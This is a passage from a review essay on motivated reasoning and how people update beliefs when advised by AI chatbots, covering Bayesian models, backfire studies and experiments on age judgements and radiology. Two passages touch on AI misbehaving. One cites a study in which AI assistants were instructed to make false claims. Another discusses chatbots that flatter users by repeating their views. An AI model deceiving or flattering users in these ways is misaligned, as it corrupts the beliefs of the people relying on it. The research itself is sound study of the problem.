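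*Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) points out that many classic studies measured how people rated evidence, which doesn't show whether the evidence changed their beliefs. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) measured both ratings and belief change. In that study, 124 students read arguments about issues such as animal testing and assisted suicide. Each student read six arguments in favour on one issue, six against on another, and three of each on a third.

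The students rated arguments for their own side as better, and those with the most extreme opinions showed the most bias. Yet on average their opinions moved towards whichever side's arguments they had read, regardless of their starting view. After reading a mixture, their opinions didn't move in either direction on average. Arguments that students rated highly moved them more, so biased ratings probably weakened the effect of unwelcome arguments, but the bias didn't reverse that effect.

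### The dispute over backfire effects

A backfire effect occurs when evidence against a belief makes someone hold it more strongly. This would be the clearest sign that people turn whatever they hear into support for their own position. Tappin and Gadsby review the evidence, beginning with a well-known 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler. After reading a correction, American conservatives in that study became more confident that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. But the effect did not appear in a second experiment, and Nyhan and Reifler found no backfire effect on stem cell research.

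Later researchers looked for backfire where it seemed most likely and rarely found it. Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 political topics, including abortion, immigration and gun violence, and found no cases of it. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, Guess and Coppock (2020) surveyed Americans on gun control about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants read about a study of state gun laws, and some read a version with the result reversed. The only hint of backlash came from people who said the issue mattered little to them and so had the least reason to defend a position. It disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

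Guess and Coppock also reran the death penalty experiment with a better design. Participants read two reports that both supported a deterrent effect, both counted against one, or were mixed or inconclusive. They answered the same questions on seven-point scales before and after reading, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' own impressions of how much their views had changed. The table shows the estimated effect of each additional report on participants' support for capital punishment and their belief that it reduces crime.

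| Participants | Belief, after a report for deterrence | Belief, after a report against | Support, after a report for deterrence | Support, after a report against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| 162 moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| 121 conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 | +0.01 | −0.26 |

All three groups moved in the same direction, but of the six increases, only the rise in liberals' belief in deterrence was statistically reliable. Liberals' beliefs responded more to reports in favour of deterrence, and conservatives' to reports against it. If each side had mainly been looking for support, the pattern should have been the reverse. People near one end of a scale have more room to move away from that end, which may explain part of the pattern.

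These results rule out a strong version of the legitimation account, in which people turn contrary facts into support for their own view. They are still consistent with a weaker version, in which people move towards unwelcome evidence, but less than they would if they didn't care about the answer.

### Conceding the fact and keeping the view

Defenders of the legitimation account can also reply that people give up a fact while keeping the view it was meant to support. The death penalty figures partly fit this reply. Each report in favour of deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points but their support for executions by only 0.01. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by 0.50 points and their support for executions by about half as much.

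Tappin and Gadsby cite a similar result from France. Supporters of Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, who saw facts favourable to immigrants changed their beliefs about immigration but not how they intended to vote. Tappin and Gadsby add that when researchers measure both beliefs and preferences, they sometimes find that preferences appear to shift away from the evidence even as beliefs move appropriately towards it.

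One explanation is that facts rarely affect the reason someone holds a view. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a distinction between surface attitudes, such as an opinion on a climate policy, and the underlying ideologies and identities. A person can change their mind about a particular fact but keep the same ideology or identity, which then leads them back to supporting much the same policy.

But people can keep a policy view without motivated reasoning. Someone who opposes executions because the state might kill an innocent person need not change her mind if she learns that they deter murder. Legitimation would be a better explanation if she had opposed executions because she thought they didn't deter murder, then found a new reason to oppose them after learning that they did. A chatbot could make this easier by suggesting the new reason.

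People also sometimes change their policy views. In another of Guess and Coppock's experiments, participants watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage. The videos in favour raised Democrats' preferred minimum wage by $1.51 an hour and Republicans' by $0.80. The videos against lowered them by $1.38 and $1.05, respectively. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, arguments from an AI also changed policy views, at least for a while. The reply therefore holds for some political views, but it can't explain away the persuasion results as a whole.

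### Trusting an AI when it agrees

Liu and Moore worried that people would dismiss an AI as biased when it challenged their political beliefs and treat it as independent when it agreed. To test this, they had participants read about an AI that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank staff. In one story, it flagged a loan manager who rejected unusually many mortgage requests from same-sex couples, a finding likely to appeal to liberals. In another, it flagged a judge who ruled unusually often against corporations in pollution cases, a finding more likely to appeal to conservatives.

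In the first experiment, 201 people each read two stories, and in the second, 301 people each read one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the person in the story should face an investigation, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair. Both samples leaned left. In the first experiment, a participant with average politics for the sample was 0.59 standard deviations less willing to act on verdicts that suited conservatives. This gap was 0.31 smaller for each standard deviation further right a participant was. In the second experiment, the gap was 0.46, and it was 0.19 smaller for each standard deviation further right.

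Agreement had a weaker and less consistent effect on trust. The equivalent shrinkage was 0.20 in the second experiment and 0.13 in the first, and the result in the first could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, Liu and Moore asked 302 people about their views on LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, and then whether the judge or loan manager should be suspended. Agreement between those views and the AI's verdict affected willingness to suspend by 0.22 on LGBTQ+ rights and 0.29 on the environment. It affected trust by only 0.12 on LGBTQ+ rights and 0.04 on the environment, and the effect on the environment was indistinguishable from zero. People's general optimism about AI predicted their trust better, at 0.26 and 0.23.

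The effect on willingness to act is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Someone might fully believe that a judge often rules against polluters and see no reason to suspend him for it. Her answer would then reflect her opinion of the judge's conduct, not the AI. The question about trust avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of how people treat the AI. Agreement had a modest effect at most on that question.

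Liu and Moore also didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI was biased or how likely it was that the judge had been unfair. Their experiments therefore show how people rate an AI that agrees or disagrees with them, and whether they would act on its verdict, but not whether the AI changes their beliefs. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so people may treat human verdicts the same way. Research on government decisions looks at a related pattern called selective adherence, in which officials follow algorithmic advice more often when it matches their stereotypes.

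Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption*, expected people to see an AI as less partisan than a journalist, and so to be fairer to an article they disagreed with if it was attributed to an AI. They recruited 477 people and analysed the 394 who had a view on gender-neutral language in Germany. Each participant read a short article for or against it, under the byline of either a journalist or a news algorithm. A person had written both articles, with wording as similar as possible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was.

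The AI byline reduced the bias, though not in the way Wischnewski and Krämer had predicted. Participants rated an article they disagreed with about 1.4 points less credible than one they agreed with when the byline named a journalist, and about 0.7 points less credible when it named an algorithm. The gap narrowed because participants rated the article they agreed with as less credible when an AI had supposedly written it. Their ratings of the article they disagreed with were about the same under either byline.

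Participants without a view on the issue rated the article about as credible as those who disagreed with it. This suggests that the bias came mainly from trusting welcome arguments too easily, as someone looking for support might. The results also suggest that in 2022 an AI's agreement gave people weaker support for their views than a journalist's did. That may not be true of everyone, since people who thought of machines as accurate and unbiased gave the AI relatively more credit. Wischnewski and Krämer didn't ask participants for their opinions again after they read the article, so the experiment can't show whether anyone ignored its arguments.

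### Calling an AI biased and still listening to it

The best evidence on whether people ignore an AI they consider biased comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison. They had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

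Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. About 34% of the unwarned participants abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The accusation of bias therefore reduced the AI's influence considerably, but most of the effect remained. This fits Aydin and Malle's finding that people can approve of an AI less and still be persuaded by it just as much.

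DiGiuseppe and Robison also analysed what participants wrote to the chatbot. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more, argued more and were not detectably more dismissive. If they had stopped listening, they would probably have written less or brushed the arguments aside. DiGiuseppe and Robison see the longer, more argumentative replies as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which party loyalty makes people look for counterarguments.

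Some of their other results fit that explanation less well. The warning had no detectably larger effect on strong partisans or on people who most distrusted the other party, although they should have had the most to defend. It also worked whether or not the misconception was in line with the participant's party. Participants may instead have taken the warning as information about the source and checked its claims more closely. A warning that ChatGPT might be biased in some unspecified way made no detectable difference, so the effect depended on the direction of the alleged bias.

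The strongest warning also reduced participants' willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations. The experiment required them to have the conversation first, but someone at home who thinks a chatbot favours the other side can avoid asking it about politics, or ask only for arguments she expects to like.

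## The case that discounting unwelcome advice can be reasonable

DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some people that ChatGPT was biased before they used it. Most users get no such warning and have to judge a chatbot partly by its answers. On a third account of advice, someone who wants only the truth and doesn't know how reliable an AI is should trust it less after it contradicts a belief she holds for good reasons. She may look just like someone who dismisses the AI because she dislikes its answer.

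### A worked example

Suppose the hospital pharmacist is 90% sure that a certain tablet must not be crushed. She has no preference about the answer, and she checks with a chatbot she has never used before. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot gets 90% of such questions right and a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. There are four possibilities, because she may be right or wrong about the tablet and the chatbot may be accurate or guessing. Multiplying the probability of each possibility by the chance that the chatbot would then give a particular answer gives the probability of both occurring together.

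| Possibility | Probability beforehand | And the AI answers "not X" | And the AI answers "X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is true, AI is accurate | 45% | 45% × 0.1 = 4.5% | 45% × 0.9 = 40.5% |
| X is true, AI is a coin toss | 45% | 45% × 0.5 = 22.5% | 45% × 0.5 = 22.5% |
| X is false, AI is accurate | 5% | 5% × 0.9 = 4.5% | 5% × 0.1 = 0.5% |
| X is false, AI is a coin toss | 5% | 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% | 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% |
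| Total | 100% | 34% | 66% |

If the chatbot answers "not X", only the third column applies, which totals 34 percentage points. The chatbot is accurate in 9 of those points, so the chance that it is accurate falls from 50% to about 26%. X is true in 27 of them, so her belief in X falls from 90% to about 79%. If the chatbot answers "X", the same steps raise the chance that it is accurate to about 62% (41 out of 66) and her belief in X to about 95% (63 out of 66).

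This calculation doesn't depend on what she wants to be true. An accurate chatbot will rarely contradict someone who is usually right, whereas one that answers at random will contradict her half the time, so a contradiction suggests that hers is the random one. It should still lower her belief in X, but by less than if she had known the chatbot was accurate, in which case her belief would have fallen to 50%.

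Her new opinion of the chatbot should also affect how much she trusts its next answer. When she asks it a yes-or-no question she knows nothing about, she should be about 75% confident in the answer if the chatbot agreed with her about the tablet, but only 61% confident if it contradicted her.

This example explains why she would think less of a chatbot that contradicts her, but not why she would treat its unwelcome answer as weaker evidence than a welcome one. Here the two answers are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. To discount the unwelcome answer, she has to suspect that the chatbot is biased toward one answer. If unreliable chatbots always claim that tablets can be crushed, a contradiction lowers her belief in X only to 84%, while agreement raises it to 99%. This may be why DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked only when it gave the direction of the bias.

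Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general version of the argument. Standard Bayesian updating takes the stated reliability of a source at face value. Their reasoner instead gives a probability τ to the source working as described and 1 − τ to its working in some other way. If σ and ρ are the chances of a given message in those two cases, she updates as though its chance were

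τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

In the pharmacist's case, τ is 0.5. If X is true, an accurate chatbot has a 0.1 chance of answering "not X" and a coin toss has a 0.5 chance. Weighting these equally gives 0.3. Noor and Yang show that a reasoner like this follows Bayes' rule but displays a form of confirmation bias. They also note that a message can arouse suspicion just by being improbable, as when a work acquaintance emails to ask for money. Incomplete trust seems to be common. In an experiment by Hu that they cite, 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust their source.

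### Why unequal treatment does not reveal a motive

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that people rated AI models that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The more strongly participants favoured one side of the topic, the more competent they found a model on that side, with correlations of 0.23 for the model arguing in favour and 0.20 for the model arguing against. These ratings show that people treat agreement and disagreement differently, but they don't establish motivated reasoning as the cause. The pharmacist has no preference about tablets, and she would also rate the agreeing chatbot as more competent. Motivated reasoning is likewise not established by the ratings of the German readers who found articles they agreed with more credible.

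Research on climate change has given this problem the most attention. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) conclude that most of the evidence fits people who want an accurate answer as well as it fits people who want a particular one. In one study, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. The knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected the message because it threatened their view. Or they may have already had little confidence in climate scientists, in which case they would have given the message little weight even if they wanted an accurate answer.

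Even a backfire effect, in which advice moves people away from the position it supports, isn't necessarily evidence of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Republicans each read one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support for action, and three reduced it. Someone who thinks a politician is well informed but has interests opposed to her own can reasonably take his recommendation as a reason to do the opposite. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that researchers have little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is rare.

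Users who discount AI advice for different reasons need different remedies. A user who doubts an AI's accuracy should respond to a good track record or to a source she already trusts. A track record would do much less to persuade a user who wants to have been right.

Druckman and McGrath do set one limit on reasonable discounting. They say a person seeking accuracy may judge evidence by her other beliefs, such as her trust in scientists, but not by the belief in question. By this standard, the pharmacist is wrong to trust the chatbot less because it contradicts her about the tablet. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, argue that she may do so, because what a source tells us is often our only clue to its reliability. A surprising claim should therefore lower both our trust in the source and our confidence in the belief it contradicts. The calculation supports Hahn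 and Harris, since the pharmacist's trust falls even though she has no desire to be proved right.

Hahn and Harris use "bias" in the statistical sense, in which a method is biased if it departs from the truth systematically across many cases. A method can sometimes give a wrong answer without being biased. To show bias in an experiment, researchers therefore have to work out what an unbiased person would have done, and Hahn and Harris think most research on motivated reasoning skips this step.

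One example comes from studies of optimism by Sharot and colleagues. Participants estimated their risk of various misfortunes, learned how common each one was, and estimated their risk again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. But Sharot and colleagues had counted news as good or bad by comparing the average risk with each person's estimate of her own. Someone with no family history of cancer can know that her risk is below average, so an average above her own estimate isn't necessarily bad news for her. When researchers simulated participants who followed Bayes' rule and had no optimism, the method still classified them as optimists.

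Hahn and Harris apply the same reasoning to Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment. If a student already had good evidence that executions deter murder, a study finding that they don't would be surprising, and she could reasonably suspect it was flawed. Students on the two sides could then rate the same pair of studies differently without either side being irrational. Hahn and Harris add that even if the two sides move apart, one of them is moving towards the truth, so average accuracy may well rise. But the experiment had equal numbers of students on each side, so equal shifts would have left the average error about the same.

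### Changing the motive

Researchers can identify a motive by changing it and seeing whether people's conclusions change too. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues that did this using a 2007 American energy law. Some participants expected to justify their position on the law, and others expected to justify their loyalty to their party. Party endorsements had no effect on the first group. The second group supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did.

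This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference in ratings, but people who expect to defend their party may give answers that support it whether or not they believe them. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly accept the need to manipulate motives, but that nobody has yet done so without confounds.

### Thaler's uninformative messages

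In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) instead designed messages that give a rational person no reason to trust or distrust their source, so any difference in trust must come from something else.

Participants first answered factual questions, such as how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message stating that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News, and accurate estimates improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

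If someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below her guess, she should expect True News and Fake News each to send "higher" half the time, so the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it. Likewise, if the pharmacist had been only 50% sure of X, either answer from the chatbot would have left her trust in it at 50%.

Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. On political questions, the 897 who preferred one of the two main parties rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically reliable on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants therefore trusted welcome messages too much and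 unwelcome ones too little. A replication a year later confirmed the results.

Doubts about a source can't explain the gap, because participants had the same two possible sources in mind whichever message they read. A tendency to change their minds slowly or cling to their priors can't explain it either, because both habits would affect the two messages equally.

Half of the participants also gave a second guess, and they were more likely to follow a message when it suited their party. If they had only wanted to show support for their party rather than report what they believed, they could have slanted their first guess and would have had no reason to slant the second one further.

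The most serious alternative is that first guesses were hasty and leaned against the participant's own party. A rational person would then show the same gap if they thought about the question again on the next page and moved towards what they really believed. Thaler found that participants spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). They probably didn't think harder about one kind, but a second look could still have moved them towards their party's view in both cases. The gap is also modest. On these questions people lean towards what suits them, though they don't believe all of it, and the account of reasonable distrust doesn't explain why they lean that way.

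### Paying people to be accurate

In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) varied how much they paid participants for accuracy. They reasoned that if people reject advice from political opponents because they dislike taking it, a large enough payment should persuade them to take it. If people sincerely think their opponents give worse advice, the payment should not change the gap between how much they use advice from opponents and from allies.

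The study's participants, 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans, rated the accuracy of ten nonpolitical headlines from 1 to 7. One headline quoted a cardiologist's advice against the keto diet. After rating a headline, participants saw a rating from someone who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, then rated the headline again. The advice always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so everyone would have earned the most by following it. The second rating was worth up to $0.01 for some participants and up to $10 for others.

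Democrats moved about 0.08 less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, on a measure similar to the weight of advice. Republicans treated the two kinds of adviser about the same. Zhang and Rand had expected the larger payment to narrow the Democrats' gap, but it had no detectable effect on it.

Participants also estimated how likely it was that their own party's members had done better at the task. Democrats were much more confident in their own side than Republicans were in theirs, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. A $10 reward for a correct answer didn't change these estimates. Participants shifted their estimates about 19 percentage points towards the other party when they learned that it had done better in 17 out of 20 comparisons, and about 12 points towards their own party when they learned the same about it.

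Democrats therefore seem to have discounted Republican advice because of a sincere but mistaken belief about its quality, which they were willing to correct. Zhang and Rand acknowledge that $10 may not have been enough to overcome a strong dislike. Their design also can't show where the belief came from. A person can deceive herself into thinking that her opponents are incompetent, and paying her to be honest won't then change her answer.

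The two experiments test different things, so their results are compatible. Zhang and Rand varied the source and used headlines on which neither party had a position. Thaler left the source unknown and varied whether the message was welcome. People may sincerely judge an adviser's competence and still be too quick to accept an answer they like. When the pharmacist asks whether to leave her job, she is closer to Thaler's participants, since she may well prefer one answer.

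### When agreement is a good sign

In the tablet example, the pharmacist can learn something from the chatbot's agreement because the chatbot reaches its answer independently. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain that agreement is a sign of quality in such cases because good judges tend to give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they make separate mistakes.

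Suppose someone gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. An independent adviser who gets 80% right will agree with her on 62% of questions, because both are right on 56% (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). An adviser who gets 60% right will agree with her on only 54%. After enough questions, she could tell which adviser was better without learning a correct answer.

Jaquiery and Yeung tested how people choose advisers in nine experiments with 360 participants. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or whether a historical event came before or after a given date. They worked with two computerised advisers in turn, then chose between them for further questions. Even when participants never learned the correct answers, they could distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisers who often agreed with them. When they had to choose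 between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, those who learned the correct answers overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those who didn't varied widely.

This suggests that many people rely on agreement only when they lack better information. People who wanted support would have kept the agreeable adviser, although few people probably care enough about the number of dots in a box to want support.

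Agreement stops being a sign of quality when the adviser tailors its answers. If the pharmacist writes that the tablet surely mustn't be crushed and the chatbot merely repeats her view, she should stay at 90%. But if she wrongly assumes that its answer is independent, she will go to 95%. If she takes a second agreeing answer as a fresh check, she will reach 97%, and the chance she gives to its being accurate will rise to 74%. (Researchers have also built Bayesian models of whole conversations with an agreeable AI.)

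If a chatbot tends to agree with its users, she should also take its contradictions more seriously. Suppose she knows that it repeats the user's view half the time and otherwise gives an independent answer that is right 90% of the time. When it contradicts her, she knows the answer is independent, so her belief in X should fall all the way to 50%. The case for discounting unwelcome advice is therefore weaker for a chatbot known to flatter its users than for one that might be slanted against them.

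When people infer an adviser's quality from agreement, advisers also have a reason to tailor what they say. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models rational readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is and think better of it when its reports match what they expected. In the model, newspapers slant their reports towards readers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about the truth. Such evidence also led Jaquiery and Yeung's participants to prefer accurate advisers.

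People can misread agreement within a single AI system too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several types of data and showed participants the answer based on each type. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether these answers agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more often when the answers agreed. Components that share an underlying model may agree without providing independent evidence.

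### The limits of the defence

The pharmacist's calculation takes her 90% confidence as given. Someone who is 90% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour would get the same numbers and also conclude that a chatbot that contradicted him was probably unreliable. He can use Bayes' rule to revise his beliefs consistently, but it doesn't make his starting point reasonable. To defend his distrust, he would have to show that his original confidence rested on good evidence.

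Judging advisers by how often they agree with you can make matters worse if you are badly misinformed. Suppose someone gets only 40% of the yes-or-no questions on some subject right. An independent adviser who gets 80% right will agree with him on 44% of the questions, and one who gets 60% right will agree on 48%. If he goes by agreement, he will prefer the worse adviser.

Hahn and Harris accept that this way of judging sources sometimes leads people to believe something false and distrust everyone who disagrees. They argue that it can still work well on average, and cite a simulation by Olsson in which simulated people learned from the world and from each other. Some ended up wrong and trusted only those who shared their error, but most converged on the truth.

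Later simulations by Hahn and other colleagues were less encouraging. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes one that compared isolated learners who kept revising their trust in a source with learners whose trust stayed fixed. Both groups first assumed that the source was right 66% of the time. When its true reliability was well above 50%, the learners who revised their trust ended up with slightly less accurate beliefs. They also failed to recognize when a source was usually wrong. One difficulty is that a learner who judges a source by her beliefs, and then uses the source to revise them, may never correct an early mistake.

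Thaler's results suggest that motives can also affect the prior. On political topics, his participants thought messages from Fake News were 6 percentage points more likely to be true than messages from True News. They showed no such preference on neutral topics. Fake News messages always pushed participants further in the direction of their original error, and Thaler infers that many of these errors came from earlier motivated reasoning. If so, someone might rationally discount unwelcome advice today because of a belief she formed by wishful thinking years ago.

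There is also evidence that people don't adjust their reliance on an AI as carefully as this account requires. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which some AI assistants were instructed to make false claims. Without feedback, participants relied on bad assistants as much as on good ones. In one experiment with feedback, they rated the bad assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials.

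## Do people discount an AI that contradicts them?

The three accounts of advice predict different reactions when an AI tells people they are wrong: they move clearly towards its answer, they barely move, or they move cautiously and then rely on the AI less. To test these predictions, researchers need to record people's beliefs as probabilities immediately before and after each piece of advice, over many questions.

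### Guessing ages from photographs

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to judge people's ages before and after receiving AI advice. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here whatever happens inside the AI to produce its advice.) Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and used a slider to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave its advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. One randomly chosen answer, from before or after the advice, determined the participant's chance of a $6 bonus, and truthful answers gave the best chance. The advice came from a real age-recognition model that was correct for 76% of the photographs, while participants' first answers were on the correct side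 of 50% only 62% of the time.

The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. Confident participants hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by 0.8 of a percentage point on average. Participants moved much more when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the AI said "over 21". Those who had put it at 90% or more lowered it from 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI said "under 21". Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer, within ten points of 50%, moved by about 8 points.

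By Bayes' rule, the AI's advice should matter most to people who are undecided, but in the experiment it mattered most to people who had said they were nearly certain. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, whatever the true age of the person being judged. A participant who starts out 50% confident that the person is over 21, and hears "over 21" from the AI, should move to 80%, a change of 30 points. For a participant who starts at 5%, there is a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) that the person is over 21 and the AI is right, and a 19% chance (0.95 × 0.2) that the person is under 21 and the AI is wrong. Her belief should rise to 4/23, or about 17%, a change of only 12 points.

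So participants moved too far when they were sure and not far enough when they were unsure. The first error may be less serious than it looks, because the calculation using Bayes' rule assumes that their initial confidence was justified. Participants typically gave their initial answer within four seconds, and they chose probabilities of 96% to 100% more often than any other range of that width, despite being wrong so often. Many of them were probably overconfident, and being contradicted may have led them to admit it.

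### Two other rules for changing one's mind

Kovach and colleagues tested two rules that don't require people to know how accurate the AI is. Under the contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, a person takes the recommendation to stand for one particular probability, ρ, and moves a fixed share of the way towards it:

new belief = ε × old belief + (1 − ε) × ρ

For "over 21", the best fit was a ρ of 85% and an ε of 0.70, which is equivalent to treating the recommendation as a numerical estimate of 85% and giving it a weight of advice of 0.30. People who start further from 85% therefore move more. Oddly, the rule also implies that someone who starts at 95% should become less sure when the AI agrees with her.

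The other rule, weighted inertial updating, avoids this. A person first checks whether her belief already fits the recommendation. If it does, she leaves it alone. If it doesn't, she moves part of the way to the nearest belief that fits. For "over 21", this gives:

new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × t, if the old belief is below t

Here t is the lowest probability she would describe as "more likely over 21". The best-fitting values were 68% for t and 0.59 for w.

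The table compares the rules when the AI's answer is "over 21". In the last two rows, the starting belief is the midpoint of a ten-point band, so participants' averages are approximate.

| First belief | Participants' average afterwards | Bayes' rule, 80% accurate AI | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 9% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | 53% | 77% | 57% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 92% | 95% |

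Even a flexible version of Bayes' rule, which lets people give too much or too little weight to the advice and to their own first belief, captured only 42% of the predictable variation in average beliefs. Each of the alternatives captured more than 90%.

These rules describe what people did but don't explain why. The success of inertial updating, however, suggests that participants took "More likely Over 21" as a statement to accept or reject, and saw no need to change their estimates if they already accepted it. On average, the AI's agreement had no detectable effect once a participant thought the person was at least 62% likely to be over 21. A participant whose estimate was 65% should have raised it to about 88% when an 80% accurate AI agreed. Participants therefore neglected useful confirmation, the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts.

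### Differences between people, and the effect of stated accuracy

Participants left the slider where it was in 78.6% of rounds. Their first leaning matched the AI's recommendation in 62.5% of rounds, so even if they never moved the slider after the AI agreed with them, they must have left it in place in at least four in ten of the rounds where the AI contradicted them. The average rise from 2.5% to 31.8% therefore probably combines some large changes of mind with many cases of no change.

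Thirty-two participants never changed an answer, and another 302 changed fewer than half of theirs. Those 32 gave first answers about as accurate as everyone else's, so they had no special reason to rely on themselves. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to each participant separately, they estimated that inertial updating better described about two thirds of them, and the flexible version of Bayes' rule the other third.

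Some of the variation between people made sense. Participants who rated the AI as more accurate in a survey after the last photograph had given its advice more weight, and those who reported more confidence in their own first answers had given it less.

Telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference. About half of the participants were told that it was right roughly 76% of the time and did better than most people. In every round, they also saw how often it was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). They changed their beliefs in almost the same way as participants who were told nothing about the AI. One likely reason is that the uninformed participants had already formed a similar opinion of it. At the end, they estimated its accuracy at 67% on average, compared with 68% in the informed group. An accuracy figure might have more effect on people who greatly overrate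 or underrate an AI.

Kovach and colleagues also tested whether people trusted the AI less after it contradicted them. When the AI had contradicted a confident participant who then barely changed their answer, participants changed their answer in 10.7% of the rounds that followed, compared with 22.0% of other rounds. But people who ignore one contradiction tend to ignore others too. After the researchers adjusted for each participant's usual behaviour and for the beliefs and advice in the next round, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance, so any loss of trust in this AI was small.

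### Radiologists and automation neglect

Professionals have more reason than the people in the age experiment to trust their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and give the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists did this with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

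By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. They did better when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

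To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a flexible version of Bayes' rule that uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds of new belief = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own belief

In Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so a person gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own. b was estimated at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With these values, a radiologist treats AI evidence that favours an abnormality by 4 to 1 as if the ratio were only about 1.4 to 1. If she had been undecided, she would then put the probability of an abnormality at 59% instead of 80%.

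Automation neglect differs from discounting contradiction because the weight b is the same whether the AI agrees or disagrees. A radiologist with a low b gives the AI too little weight in both cases. She may have a low opinion of AI, or find it easier to use evidence she has seen herself. The estimate is therefore no evidence that radiologists were protecting their first diagnosis.

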